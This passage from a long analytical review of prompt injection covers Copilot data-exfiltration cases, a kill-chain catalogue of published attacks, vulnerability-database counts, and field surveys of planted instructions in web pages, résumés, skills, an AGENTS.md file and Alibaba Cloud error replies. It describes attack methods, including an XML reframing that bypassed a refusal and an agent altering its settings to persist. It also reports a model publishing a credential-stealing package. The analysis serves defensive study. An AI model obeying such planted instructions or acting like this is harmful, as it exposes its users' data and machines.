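| CoSnitch | Copilot's page fetching | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | Unknown |

The last column is mostly empty because Microsoft runs these assistants on its own servers and can change them without sending customers an update. As with OpenAI's fix for ZombieAgent, outsiders can see only that the attack has stopped working.

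### Did Microsoft close exits or raise the cost?

One reading of this record is that each fix blocked one route for getting data out but left the underlying cause in place. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the routes kept changing, but the way attackers got in barely changed between EchoLeak and ReLeak. Both times, a stranger sent an email worded like an ordinary request, and it got past Microsoft's defences against injection. Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

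Microsoft's long series of closed exits isn't necessarily a sign of negligence. Rehberger thinks a vendor can realistically enforce a rule only at the exit, because prompt injection has no deterministic fix. If he's right, a vendor doing its job well would also close many exits. Microsoft can still be criticized for closing them one at a time. Bing was on the published list for more than a year before ReLeak.

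The other reading is that each fix made attacks harder. Rehberger has some evidence for this. A few weeks before his talk in 2026, he retried one of his attacks on the consumer Copilot, and the assistant consistently blocked the document that carried it. Microsoft could no longer reproduce the attack either. He attributes this to better guardrails and input filtering, which act on content as it enters the system. Microsoft 365 Copilot had also become less likely to reveal its hidden instructions. It refused to list its tools when he asked directly, but listed them when he asked for the names inside an XML document, which he describes as a quick bypass.

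None of the finders say how many attempts or hours their attacks took, so there is no direct measure of effort. The gaps between discoveries are a poor substitute because they also depend on how many people were looking. About five months passed between the EchoLeak fix and Rehberger's report of the font leak, and about nine more before Cato began to report ReLeak. SearchLeak came during those nine months, so the gaps don't show a clear slowdown. Cato's use of AI agents is also ambiguous. Cato may have used them because working by hand had become too slow, or just because they were cheap.

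Both readings can be true, because a fix can block one route for getting data out and also make the next attack harder to find. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the evidence for the first reading is much stronger, since the same team got in with the same kind of email more than a year later. The evidence that attacks are getting harder to find comes from a handful of retests, and the clearest of these was on the other product.

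The consumer Copilot doesn't clearly fit either reading. Reprompt and CoSnitch get data out by the same route, and Microsoft patched CoSnitch seven months after Reprompt. If CoSnitch worked until then, the January patch for Reprompt left that route open. The patch may have blocked one way in for attackers by stopping links from running requests automatically, but even this is uncertain, because Varonis had reported CoSnitch a month before the patch.

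Microsoft could test the two readings by putting the original EchoLeak email into a test copy of the current Copilot, reopening the old exits, and counting how often the model still tries to send the data out. A rate close to the old one would show that the fixes had left the cause in place, while a much lower rate would show that they had done more than close exits, at least against that email. Outsiders can't run this test on the real product because, with the exits closed, they can't see whether the model obeyed.

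### Closing many exits at once

A vendor can also block many routes for stolen data at once. Rehberger says that Google and OpenAI let their assistants open a web address on their own only if the company's search index already lists it as public. An address that an attacker has just made up to hold a stolen password won't be in the index. Small amounts of data can still leak, so he recommends the rule as a way to prevent large-scale theft. At the time of his talk, he didn't think Copilot had anything similar.

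The rule would have to cover every part of the product that can make a request. ReLeak's document route shows how hard that is, because the request came from software that processes files after the conversation ends. Each new feature can add another such part, and someone has to notice it and apply the rule there too. Microsoft has 80 products called Copilot, and large companies with that many products tend to get this kind of work wrong.

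### One vendor and no known victims

Microsoft may not be typical. Its assistants have unusually wide access to company data, which attracts researchers, and a long list of reported flaws could reflect that attention more than poor engineering. The same few people also found most of these flaws. One team found both EchoLeak and ReLeak, so their similarity may partly reflect that team's habits. Cato, Varonis and Radware all sell security products.

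Nobody has identified a victim. Ravia says that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, Cato knew of none affected by ReLeak, and Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. This evidence is limited because some of these attacks leave little for a customer to find. As of April 2026, according to Microsoft's documentation, changes to Copilot's memory didn't appear in its audit logs. When a vendor's own server sends the stolen data, the customer's monitoring may not detect it either. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives the example of ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT in which the request came from OpenAI's side. Microsoft can more easily search its own records, but the public knows only its conclusion about EchoLeak, not how it reached it.

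## Catalogues of published attacks: has the number of stages grown?

A case report describes only one attack, so finding out whether attacks have gained stages requires comparing many of them in the same terms. Brodt and colleagues did this for 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, recording which of the seven stages of their kill chain each one reached. They conclude that coverage of the kill chain "has increased steadily over time".

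### The count

This table gives their counts. The means in the last column don't appear in their paper but follow from its figures.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Four or more | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% | 4.0 |

No attack reached six or seven stages. The mean rose by 1.1 stages between 2023 and 2024 but by only 0.2 after that, so "steadily" overstates how even the rise was. Most of the rise also depends on the 2023 mean, which is based on three cases.

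Fisher's exact test estimates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed if both periods had the same share of long attacks. Brodt and colleagues didn't run the test, but it can be calculated from their counts. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.47 for 7 of 12 against 15 of 21, and about 0.20 even for 0 of 3 against 7 of 12. With so few cases, the test could easily miss a real increase, so these results don't show that growth stopped in 2024. The test also assumes random samples, which these aren't.

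### Where the extra stages come from

All 36 cases have initial access and an action on objective, since otherwise there would be no attack to report. Brodt and colleagues also identify privilege escalation in 33 of them. Nearly every case therefore has at least three stages, and any further stages mostly depend on whether the attack persists or spreads. Persistence appears in none of the 2023 cases, 5 of the 12 from 2024, and 12 of the 21 after that. Lateral movement appears in none of the 2023 cases, 3 from 2024, and 8 after that. Reconnaissance appears in only one case, and command and control in two.

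These totals are so small that a single judgement can change them substantially. Brodt and colleagues define persistence as a foothold that lasts "across different sessions", but they count it as a stage of Reprompt, the attack on Microsoft's consumer Copilot, where it lasted for one session. On a strict reading, Reprompt would drop from five stages to three, because it would lose both persistence and command and control, which depends on persistence.

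It is just as hard to judge whether an attack includes privilege escalation. EchoLeak is coded as having this stage because Copilot automatically mixed the attacker's email with internal documents, and GeminiJack, a similar attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, because it needed no click. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a map of prompt injection techniques, treats both features as ways of delivering an attack. Without the privilege escalation stage, each attack would have three stages, and the share of attacks with four or more in 2025–26 would fall to 13 of 21, or 62%, barely above the 2024 figure. However, EchoLeak also got past a classifier, so a coder could still justify counting privilege escalation for that attack.

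The most consequential judgement is how many stages to count in the 2023 work of Greshake and colleagues. Brodt and colleagues count three, leaving out the mock applications. Including those applications and pooling their stages would give six, which would raise the 2023 mean to 3.7, almost the same as in 2024. Pooling is a generous way to count, but the decision about this study can remove most of the trend.

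Adding more cases from 2023 would probably have the opposite effect. Brodt and colleagues cite two studies from that year that are not among the 36: one, co-written by Nassi, on injections hidden in images and sounds, and another on automatically generated jailbreaks. Both would probably have scored two or three.

Some other checks support the trend. The paper's January 2026 version had only five stages, because it left out reconnaissance and included command and control in persistence. Under that list, three attacks would each have one fewer stage, but all three would still have at least four, so the longer list didn't create the rise in long attacks.

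Johann Rehberger found 12 of the 36 attacks, so looking at his alone roughly holds the attacker constant. His one attack from 2023 has three stages, his five from 2024 average 3.8, and his six from 2025 average 4.0. The pattern is nearly the same in the full set, so the increase doesn't come only from more ambitious researchers joining the field. However, the products he attacked were also gaining features.

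### How the cases were chosen and coded

Brodt and colleagues call their cases "prominent" studies and incidents affecting production systems, but they give no rule for what counts as prominent. Not all the cases affected production systems, either. Morris II, for example, ran on a test setup.

They also don't name who did the coding, or report whether two people coded the same cases and how often those two agreed. Other reviews have done more. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, coders classified attacks independently and settled disagreements using rules fixed in advance. They disagreed, for example, about a backdoor (a hidden behaviour planted in a model) that takes effect when the agent uses a tool. The rule was to classify an attack by its cause, not by the stage at which the damage appears. Anyone coding attacks by kill-chain stage would need many rules like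 this.

Nassi and other colleagues developed three of the 36 attacks: Morris II, the calendar invitation, and an earlier attack that is the only one in the set to include reconnaissance. All three have five stages, and they make up a third of the five-stage attacks. Without them, the share with four or more stages would still rise, from 5 of 10 in 2024 to 14 of 20 in 2025–26, so the trend doesn't depend on them. But a second coder would be useful, because an author gave his own attacks the maximum score.

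The paper also gives different totals for attacks with four or more stages: 15 in the introduction, at least 21 in the abstract and 22 in the summary table. The rows of the case table add up to 22, so that is probably right. The 15 may be a leftover, since it matches the count for 2025–26 alone. The text reports two five-stage attacks in 2024, but the table has three, and the number of 2024 attacks with persistence is five in one place and six in another. The paper also lists Reprompt under enterprise tools, though the attack didn't affect Microsoft's enterprise assistant. None of these slips changes the overall picture.

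A better-documented method would still not correct for which attacks get published. The first worm for email assistants merits a conference talk, but researchers have little reason to write up another email that leaks data through an image link, which leads at best to a bug bounty payment and a quiet fix. A cataloguer looking for prominent cases would probably pass over it anyway.

This filter has also become stricter. In early 2023, getting a chatbot to follow instructions in a web page was newsworthy, so short attacks were published. By 2025 an attack usually needed something new to get attention, and adding a stage is an obvious way to make an attack new. Published attacks would therefore have become longer even if the typical attack had stayed the same. A fairer measure would be a random sample of each year's reports to a single bug bounty programme, including unremarkable ones.

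Researchers' interests shape the record in other ways. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a systematic review of 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, found 3.9 papers on attacks for every one on defences. It also found a fourteenfold gap between coverage of agents' inputs and coverage of their actions.

### The argument for "promptware"

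The catalogue is part of a larger argument about what to call these attacks. The January version defines promptware as any input meant to exploit a model inside an application and cause malicious activity using the application's permissions, and calls it a distinct class of malware. The February version calls it a class of "malware execution mechanism", a more modest claim, since the prompt may only start other malicious software.

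In their essay for Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues argue that the term "prompt injection" sounds like one simple flaw and encourages defenders to concentrate on keeping malicious text out. They think nobody can do this reliably with current models, so defenders should assume that the attacker will get in and try to stop the attack at a later stage. An assistant with no memory, no connections to other systems and no powerful tools is less dangerous than one with all of these, even if both are equally easy to inject.

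They also assessed 21 types of defence by the stage each one addresses, how much it reduces usability, and what it takes to deploy and maintain. An assistant can hinder persistence by asking the user before it saves a memory. Software can detect a worm by comparing what an assistant writes with what it has just read. A company can detect data theft by planting canary tokens, unique strings whose appearance outside the company reveals a leak.

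Brodt and colleagues found many defences against entry and jailbreaks, but only three that address lateral movement, three for command and control and none for reconnaissance. They rated every defence that could prevent an attack, rather than just make it less likely, as significantly reducing usability. These ratings are based on judgement, not experiments.

*Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a review of the January version by the security vendor Kodem, agrees that injection is only the way in but objects to treating jailbreaks as privilege escalation. It argues that a model's power to act comes from the permissions of its tools and the software that enforces them, not from its willingness to act, and that many serious failures need no jailbreak. Kodem worries that the label will lead teams to focus on making models more obedient while leaving the permissions too broad.

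Kodem also finds the comparison with malware imprecise, because a prompt isn't an executable program, planted text may not resurface, and an attack can spread only where people's workflows carry it. The first point is weak, since plenty of ordinary malware consists of scripts that another program interprets. The other two are better, because a conventional worm runs its own code on each machine, while Morris II depends on an assistant retrieving the right email.

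Kodem asked whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way. The February version added the table of 36 cases, which lets readers check the classifications but doesn't show whether two analysts would agree. Kodem also wanted the evidence graded, with peer-reviewed demonstrations separated from preprints, vendor blogs and anecdotes. The table still gives a newspaper's test of ChatGPT's search tool the same standing as an academic experiment.

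Another objection is that stages may not be the best unit of analysis. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks the attack into components that an attacker can swap independently, and treats the kill chain as an optional view of the same attack. Two attacks can have the same components but no words in common, which is why filters that look for known phrases miss them. Counting stages can't capture this kind of variation.

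Fourteen of the 36 attacks in the catalogue neither persist nor spread, so defences against persistence or spread wouldn't have stopped them. All 36 end in some action, so restricting that action is the only later-stage defence that could apply to every attack. This is close to Kodem's advice, and it holds whether or not the attacks are classed as malware.

### What vulnerability databases count

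Vulnerability databases hold many routine cases, so their bias is roughly the opposite of the catalogue's. A researcher needs a new idea to get a conference talk, but a CVE, the public identifier for a software flaw, only requires that someone report a flaw and an authorised organisation accept it.

Counting the relevant records takes more than a keyword search. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned MCP or the Model Context Protocol. They found 119, but only 24 passed their checks. "MCP" also has meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers and healthcare, so a keyword search alone would have counted about five times as many records as were relevant.

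Most of the 24 are conventional software bugs. In 18, the software passed input to a sensitive operation without checking it properly. Sixteen involve command injection, remote code execution or path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder). He and colleagues note that attackers can exploit many of the server flaws without involving a model. Similarly, the security firm Expel tracks 50 CVEs associated with Anthropic's Claude and reports that the exposure lies entirely in the tools around the model.

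CVE records also don't include the number of stages in an attack. Anthropic's MCP server for git, for example, passed arguments to git commands without sanitizing them. An attacker could exploit this by controlling the program that called the server, or by using a prompt injection to influence the arguments. The flaw gets one CVE whether it is the whole attack or a middle step in a longer chain.

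The 24 records also do not reveal a trend over time. Many gave only the year, and the software from He and colleagues filled in 1 January, so fourteen appear to date from January 2025. Seven more date from January 2026.

More CVEs could mean that developers are making more mistakes, that there is more software, or that more people are looking. The number of people looking clearly matters. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a scanning tool that found 67 vulnerable MCP servers, all of which received CVEs. The project's collection of servers whose CVEs were already public contained 63. The project therefore more than doubled the number of known cases in its collection, without any change in how safely people write MCP servers.

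The amount of MCP software has also grown quickly. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and according to *Exposed by Design* (2026), an earlier study measured 7,973 servers. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search 19,077 MCP repositories for flaws. Kumar's *MCP Security Statistics 2026* reports over 10,000 active public servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the development kits. These figures count different things, so dividing the number of CVEs by any of them wouldn't give a meaningful rate. Running the same test on comparable samples of servers each year would give a useful one.

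*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 2,130 CVEs disclosed across all AI software in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. Cynet, another security vendor, reports the same growth rate and says AI's share of all CVEs reached a record 4.42%. The number of AI-related CVEs therefore seems to be growing faster than the total. But this category covers far more than language-model applications, and AI products have multiplied too.

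The figures for 2026 will be even harder to interpret, because AI tools now search for flaws in all kinds of software. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST, an association of security response teams, has forecast roughly 66,000 CVEs for the year. The running count was more than 46% above FIRST's original forecast, partly because of changes in reporting. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, over three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April. A similar jump in CVEs for agents would be weak evidence that agents had become less secure.

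Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* adds that hundreds of organisations assign CVEs, each with its own practices and backlog. It dates one acceleration in the overall CVE count to October 2022, before the current AI tools existed. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), with co-authors at NIST, examined a decade of records and found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack.

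### The OWASP lists

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten greatest risks to language-model applications. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* dates the first list to 2023. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes how the ranks changed in the latest version, published in August 2026:

| 2026 | Risk | Previous list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
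| 2 | Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency: more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain: compromised components | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption: running up computing costs | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Exposure of hidden context, such as the system prompt | 7 |
| 9 | Weaknesses in the databases used for retrieval | 8 |
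| 10 | Improper handling of the model's output | 5 |

The ranks are relative, so prompt injection could stay first while becoming more or less common. The list doesn't count stages, though the 2026 entry for prompt injection covers instructions that persist in memory. OWASP (2025) started a separate list for agents, and its first entry is goal hijacking.

Earlier versions of the OWASP ranking relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to project co-chair Steve Wilson, quoted by ReversingLabs, the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers sorted them.

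Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident data. Invicti reports that the vote and the data largely agree on excessive agency, which fits the view that the damage depends on what a model is allowed to do.

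OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried injection. Public databases also miss many flaws that vendors fix on their own servers, and they may record others under another name. Rehberger's GitHub Copilot attack, for example, was labelled "command injection", so a classifier that read only the label would have little reason to count it as prompt injection.

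## Observation of attacks outside the laboratory

Attempts at prompt injection are easy to find, but there is much less evidence that they have worked. Public incident databases contain few successful cases. Several groups have searched web pages, job applications, links in emails and add-ons for agents, and found thousands of instructions that third parties had planted for AI systems. Most were crude, and many were jokes or attempts to keep bots away.

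### Hidden instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses and returned 27,860 matches, more than half of which were false alarms, such as tutorials on the subject. The remaining 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million, and came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

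Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers, supplied another 3,312 injections. These don't help to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers asked the services only for pages that matched. They do add to the picture of what people want from AI systems. Some of the 15,387 injections have more than one aim:

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
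| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override its task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is a request for random numbers. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had planted about 81% of the injections on their own sites, while fewer than 2% were in comments or other user posts. Attackers who hide text on somebody else's website, a standard scenario in the research literature, are therefore rare in this sample. The typical author is a site owner annoyed by scrapers (programs that copy web content in bulk). This is still prompt injection, since owning a website doesn't give the owner authority over a visitor's model, but few people would call it an attack on the visitor.

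Google ran a similar search and published the results in April 2026. It compared several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. It found pranks, attempts to get assistants to recommend a business, and a page that lured AI readers to another page that never finished loading. A few injections were designed to steal data or delete the user's files. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

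Google also reports that the number of injections it classified as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the underlying counts, so the absolute size of the increase is unknown.

Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases from its own monitoring in March 2026. One page told AI systems to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another told them to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 classified 14.2% of the injections it saw as attempts at data destruction, which it rates as critical. It bases these ratings on the attacker's intent, regardless of whether the attack could have worked. For example, it rated as critical a hidden line on a website that told AI systems to delete their database.

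Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it scanned, and its figures disagree in places. The share of injections meant to get past content moderation is 9.5% in the text, which would make this the third most common aim, but 5.5% in the chart. Unit 42's sample also looks very different from that of Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42 found that 37.8% of injections were visible, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible ones, or 1.5% of their total. About half of theirs were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display.

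Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten cases from live sites, including attempts at financial fraud and API key theft. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did, however, take the reuse of templates across domains as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases. But reuse is weak evidence of organisation, because people also copy jokes and anti-scraping tips from each other.

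Many of the injections are old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. The sample leaves out injections that disappeared before October 2025, so this figure is not an estimate of the share of injections that last a year. In January 2026, the researchers revisited the injections in the visible structure of pages and found that about a third had gone.

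### What happens when a model reads them

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found on 13 models. Each model had to summarise the web page containing the injection, which it received in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials (1.6%).

Models complied in 3.9% of trials when they received only the page's text, and in 0.2% when they received the server's full response. Small models given plain text complied most often, in 8% of trials. The full response shows that an instruction was hidden, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence. The full response is also much longer, and about a quarter of those trials ended in errors, often because the page didn't fit in the model's context window, so some of the apparent resistance is failure to read the page.

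In six trials, the model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates come from models that wrote summaries without using tools, and an agent with access to a mailbox might be more or less vulnerable. The tests also used attacks found on the web, most of which had not been tuned against current models. An attacker who tests his text first, as the MemGhost researchers did, can expect much higher success rates.

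The most elaborate page in Unit 42's collection was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", apparently designed to get past an AI system that screens advertisements. The page contained 24 injection attempts, using tiny type, off-screen text, encodings and several languages, so that one might work if the others failed. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, but it knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack getting past a deployed ad checker.

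### Job applicants and marketing departments

Some of the best field data comes from hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained text that a computer would read but a person wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white background. The share jumped in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of such résumés kept growing because more people were applying.

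More than 90% of the hidden passages behind that 1% figure contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills. Zhang and colleagues count this as "data injection", but it may be aimed at ordinary keyword matching as much as at a language model. If prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions, the figure drops to fewer than about 200 résumés, or at most one in a thousand.

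That is still far above the rate of eight per million for web pages, probably because an applicant has more to gain. The two studies also looked for different things. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that command a model to drop its task, which explains why 99% of what they found does so. Their search would have missed a hidden list of skills.

Companies have also started writing to assistants' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft described "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies in links sent by email. All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free software lets any website add such a button.

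The user clicks the button willingly but hasn't agreed to the second instruction, so this is persistent prompt injection in commercial use. The method closely resembles Reprompt, which Varonis had demonstrated on Microsoft's own consumer assistant. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, but doesn't say how many people clicked or whether anyone's assistant later gave worse advice.

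### Malicious skills

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a new task. Criminals have published skills that steal passwords, and this is probably the clearest field evidence that people attack agents for gain.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, cites the security firm Snyk, which found a critical issue in 13.4% of the skills it examined. Snyk's figure also covers carelessness, such as exposed passwords, so the two figures don't conflict.

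The 157 skills contained 632 labelled vulnerabilities, about four each, and 80% had at least three, which makes attacks in the field look fairly complex. The attacks in *MalSkillBench* (2026) look simpler. Of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, a public skill registry, 607 used the same trick of offering a harmless service but presenting the malware as a separate program that the user or agent must install first.

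Both can be right, because an attacker can combine several techniques in one skill and then publish hundreds of near-copies. Trent says a single attacker was behind more than half of the 157. The number of malicious skills is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers, and a few large campaigns can dominate any average.

This counts as prompt injection if the agent follows the false instruction and installs the program, because the skill's author has then used planted text to make a model act against its user. If the user installs it, the author has used the older trick of a fake software download.

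### The AGENTS.md file

In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security reported a planted AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. Programmers put these files in project folders to tell coding agents how to work there. The planted file looked like engineering guidelines, but it instructed the agent to install function-color, a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the file was aimed at OpenAI's Codex, and Forever's software stopped the attack, but nobody knew how the file had got there.

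The find itself establishes only that someone attempted a prompt injection on a real machine, using a package from a criminal campaign, and that the attempt failed.

Forever reports more alarming figures from later tests. When the researchers opened Codex in a folder containing the file and gave it any task, it ran the attacker's package in over 90% of attempts. It first changed its own settings so that every later session on the computer would also run the attacker's command. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the package that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine.

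The tests also required Codex to trust the folder, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. Forever chose Downloads because a website can save a file there without asking. The original file could plausibly have arrived this way, but there is no evidence that it did. Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads.

Forever's researchers then wrote a similar file for Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude was harder to manipulate, but a different attack, which sent the user's login token to the attacker's server, succeeded about half the time. No one has reported finding this file on a real victim's machine, which is expected because the researchers wrote it themselves.

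### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

Legitimate companies also send instructions to other people's agents, and Alibaba Cloud has admitted doing so. In December 2026, a developer wrote on the Chinese forum V2EX that his queries to the company's cloud services had started to return errors containing a long block of English text. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the text contained instructions for the AI agent to send back the computer's login name and public IP address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task, operating instructions and tools.

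The developer checked whether someone had tampered with his connection. The responses carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain and appeared only when a request included the exact identifying string of the company's command-line tool. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the responses. The company then confirmed that the responses were genuine. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer return such information as prompts.

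This was prompt injection, whatever the motive. Alibaba Cloud may block a customer it suspects of abuse, but it has no authority to tell the customer's agent to disclose its operating instructions or details of the computer it runs on. The developer supplied none of this information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did.

Many website owners in the web survey also wanted to identify bots, but a cloud provider's reply goes to an agent that may hold the customer's credentials and can reasonably treat the provider as a source of useful information.

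### Real losses, with or without injection

Freysa, the agent that gave away $47,000 in November 2024, was built for a game that invited players to attack it. The case shows that an injected message can move money if an agent controls a wallet and no other safeguard blocks the transfer. It is not evidence that thieves are doing this to people who have not agreed to take part.

In September 2026, the security firm Mandiant reported a break-in. According to Trent, an attacker hijacked an active session of an AI coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. Once installed, the package stole login tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories and poisoned a package the company had published.

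This chain is longer than any other in this section, but it isn't clear that the attacker used prompt injection. Trent doesn't explain how the attacker took over the session. A stolen login would have been enough, and in that case the attacker was using the assistant as its owner would. Everything after the recommendation was conventional malware.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. Trent describes a security test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet by mistake. The model found setup instructions that mentioned a nonexistent package. On the assumption that it was still in a simulation, it created the package, which steals credentials, and published it. The package ran on 15 real systems. A catalogue of "AI agent attacks" could easily include this case, even though no outsider had planted anything.

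### Field attacks have fewer stages

The table applies the seven stages of Brodt and colleagues to the field cases. They didn't code these cases themselves, and another coder might add or remove a stage in several rows.

| Field case | Prompt injection? | Stages attempted | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on web pages | Yes | Access and action, often with a jailbreak | 1.6% of trials |
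| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Yes | Access, persistence, action | Varied by assistant |
| Malicious skills | If the agent obeys | Usually access and action | Unknown |
| AGENTS.md | Yes | Access, persistence, action | Stopped on the real machine |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | Access, reconnaissance, action | None |
| Freysa | Yes, direct | Access, jailbreak, action | $47,000, in a game |
| Mandiant's case | Unclear | Access, lateral movement, action | Yes |

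The clear cases of injection have two or three stages, compared with an average of four for the published attacks of 2025 and early 2026. Unlike some researchers' attacks, none of these cases involves spreading from one assistant to another or receiving new instructions from a server.

One explanation is that simple attacks are enough. A marketing department doesn't need a worm to get recommendations, and a thief can get passwords with a fake prerequisite. Google adds that even when an injection succeeded, AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably, which would have made an elaborate attack not worth the effort. It expects this to change as agents become more capable.

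The other explanation is that the searches mostly find crude attacks. A search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would have missed EchoLeak, which was worded as an ordinary request to an employee. Published demonstrations, in contrast, overrepresent complicated attacks because researchers look for what is new and complicated. The gap between field and laboratory is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, but nobody knows by how much.

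As in the case reports, an attack that takes more effort does not necessarily have more stages. The scam advertisement with 24 hidden messages must have taken more work than a "Summarize with AI" button, but only the button has a persistence stage.

### Blind spots

The web surveys did not cover the channels used in the most serious demonstrations. EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and Morris II all began with an email, and the attacks on Gemini began with a calendar invitation. Common Crawl contains no emails or calendar invitations, and it also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues add that a website could show its injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Their search would also miss instructions in images and many instructions in languages other than English.

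Mail providers could search for the more serious attacks, and Microsoft has made a start. In its study, Microsoft searched links to AI assistants for words such as "remember". That search wouldn't have found instructions in the body of a message.

Victims can't be expected to report attacks they don't notice. In many of the demonstrations, the user received a normal summary while the data was sent out without their knowledge. Someone whose assistant recommends the wrong supplier has no reason to suspect a button they clicked weeks earlier. Investigators may also struggle to identify an attack, because a log can record that an assistant opened an email and then fetched a web address without preserving the text that connected the two actions.

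Security firms see more, but only on their customers' machines. Forever's customers have bought software that monitors coding agents, so they are unlikely to be typical, and the share of them who work in the Downloads folder may not match the share among other users. Unit 42's percentages have the same weakness, and nobody outside the company knows what total they are based on.

Sometimes people discover an injection only because they happen to read text meant for a machine. The Alibaba Cloud developer noticed that his queries were failing and looked at the error messages himself. If his agent had sent the requested details without telling him and then retried the query, he might never have known about the injection.

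## Controlled experiments on defences

In a controlled experiment, researchers plant every injection themselves, so they can count how many the assistant reads and how many it follows, which nobody can do outside the laboratory. They can also repeat an attack with and without a defence, which outsiders can't do with Microsoft's Copilot.

A defence may score misleadingly well because researchers tested it only against old attacks, or because the agent no longer completes its tasks.

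### How AgentDojo works

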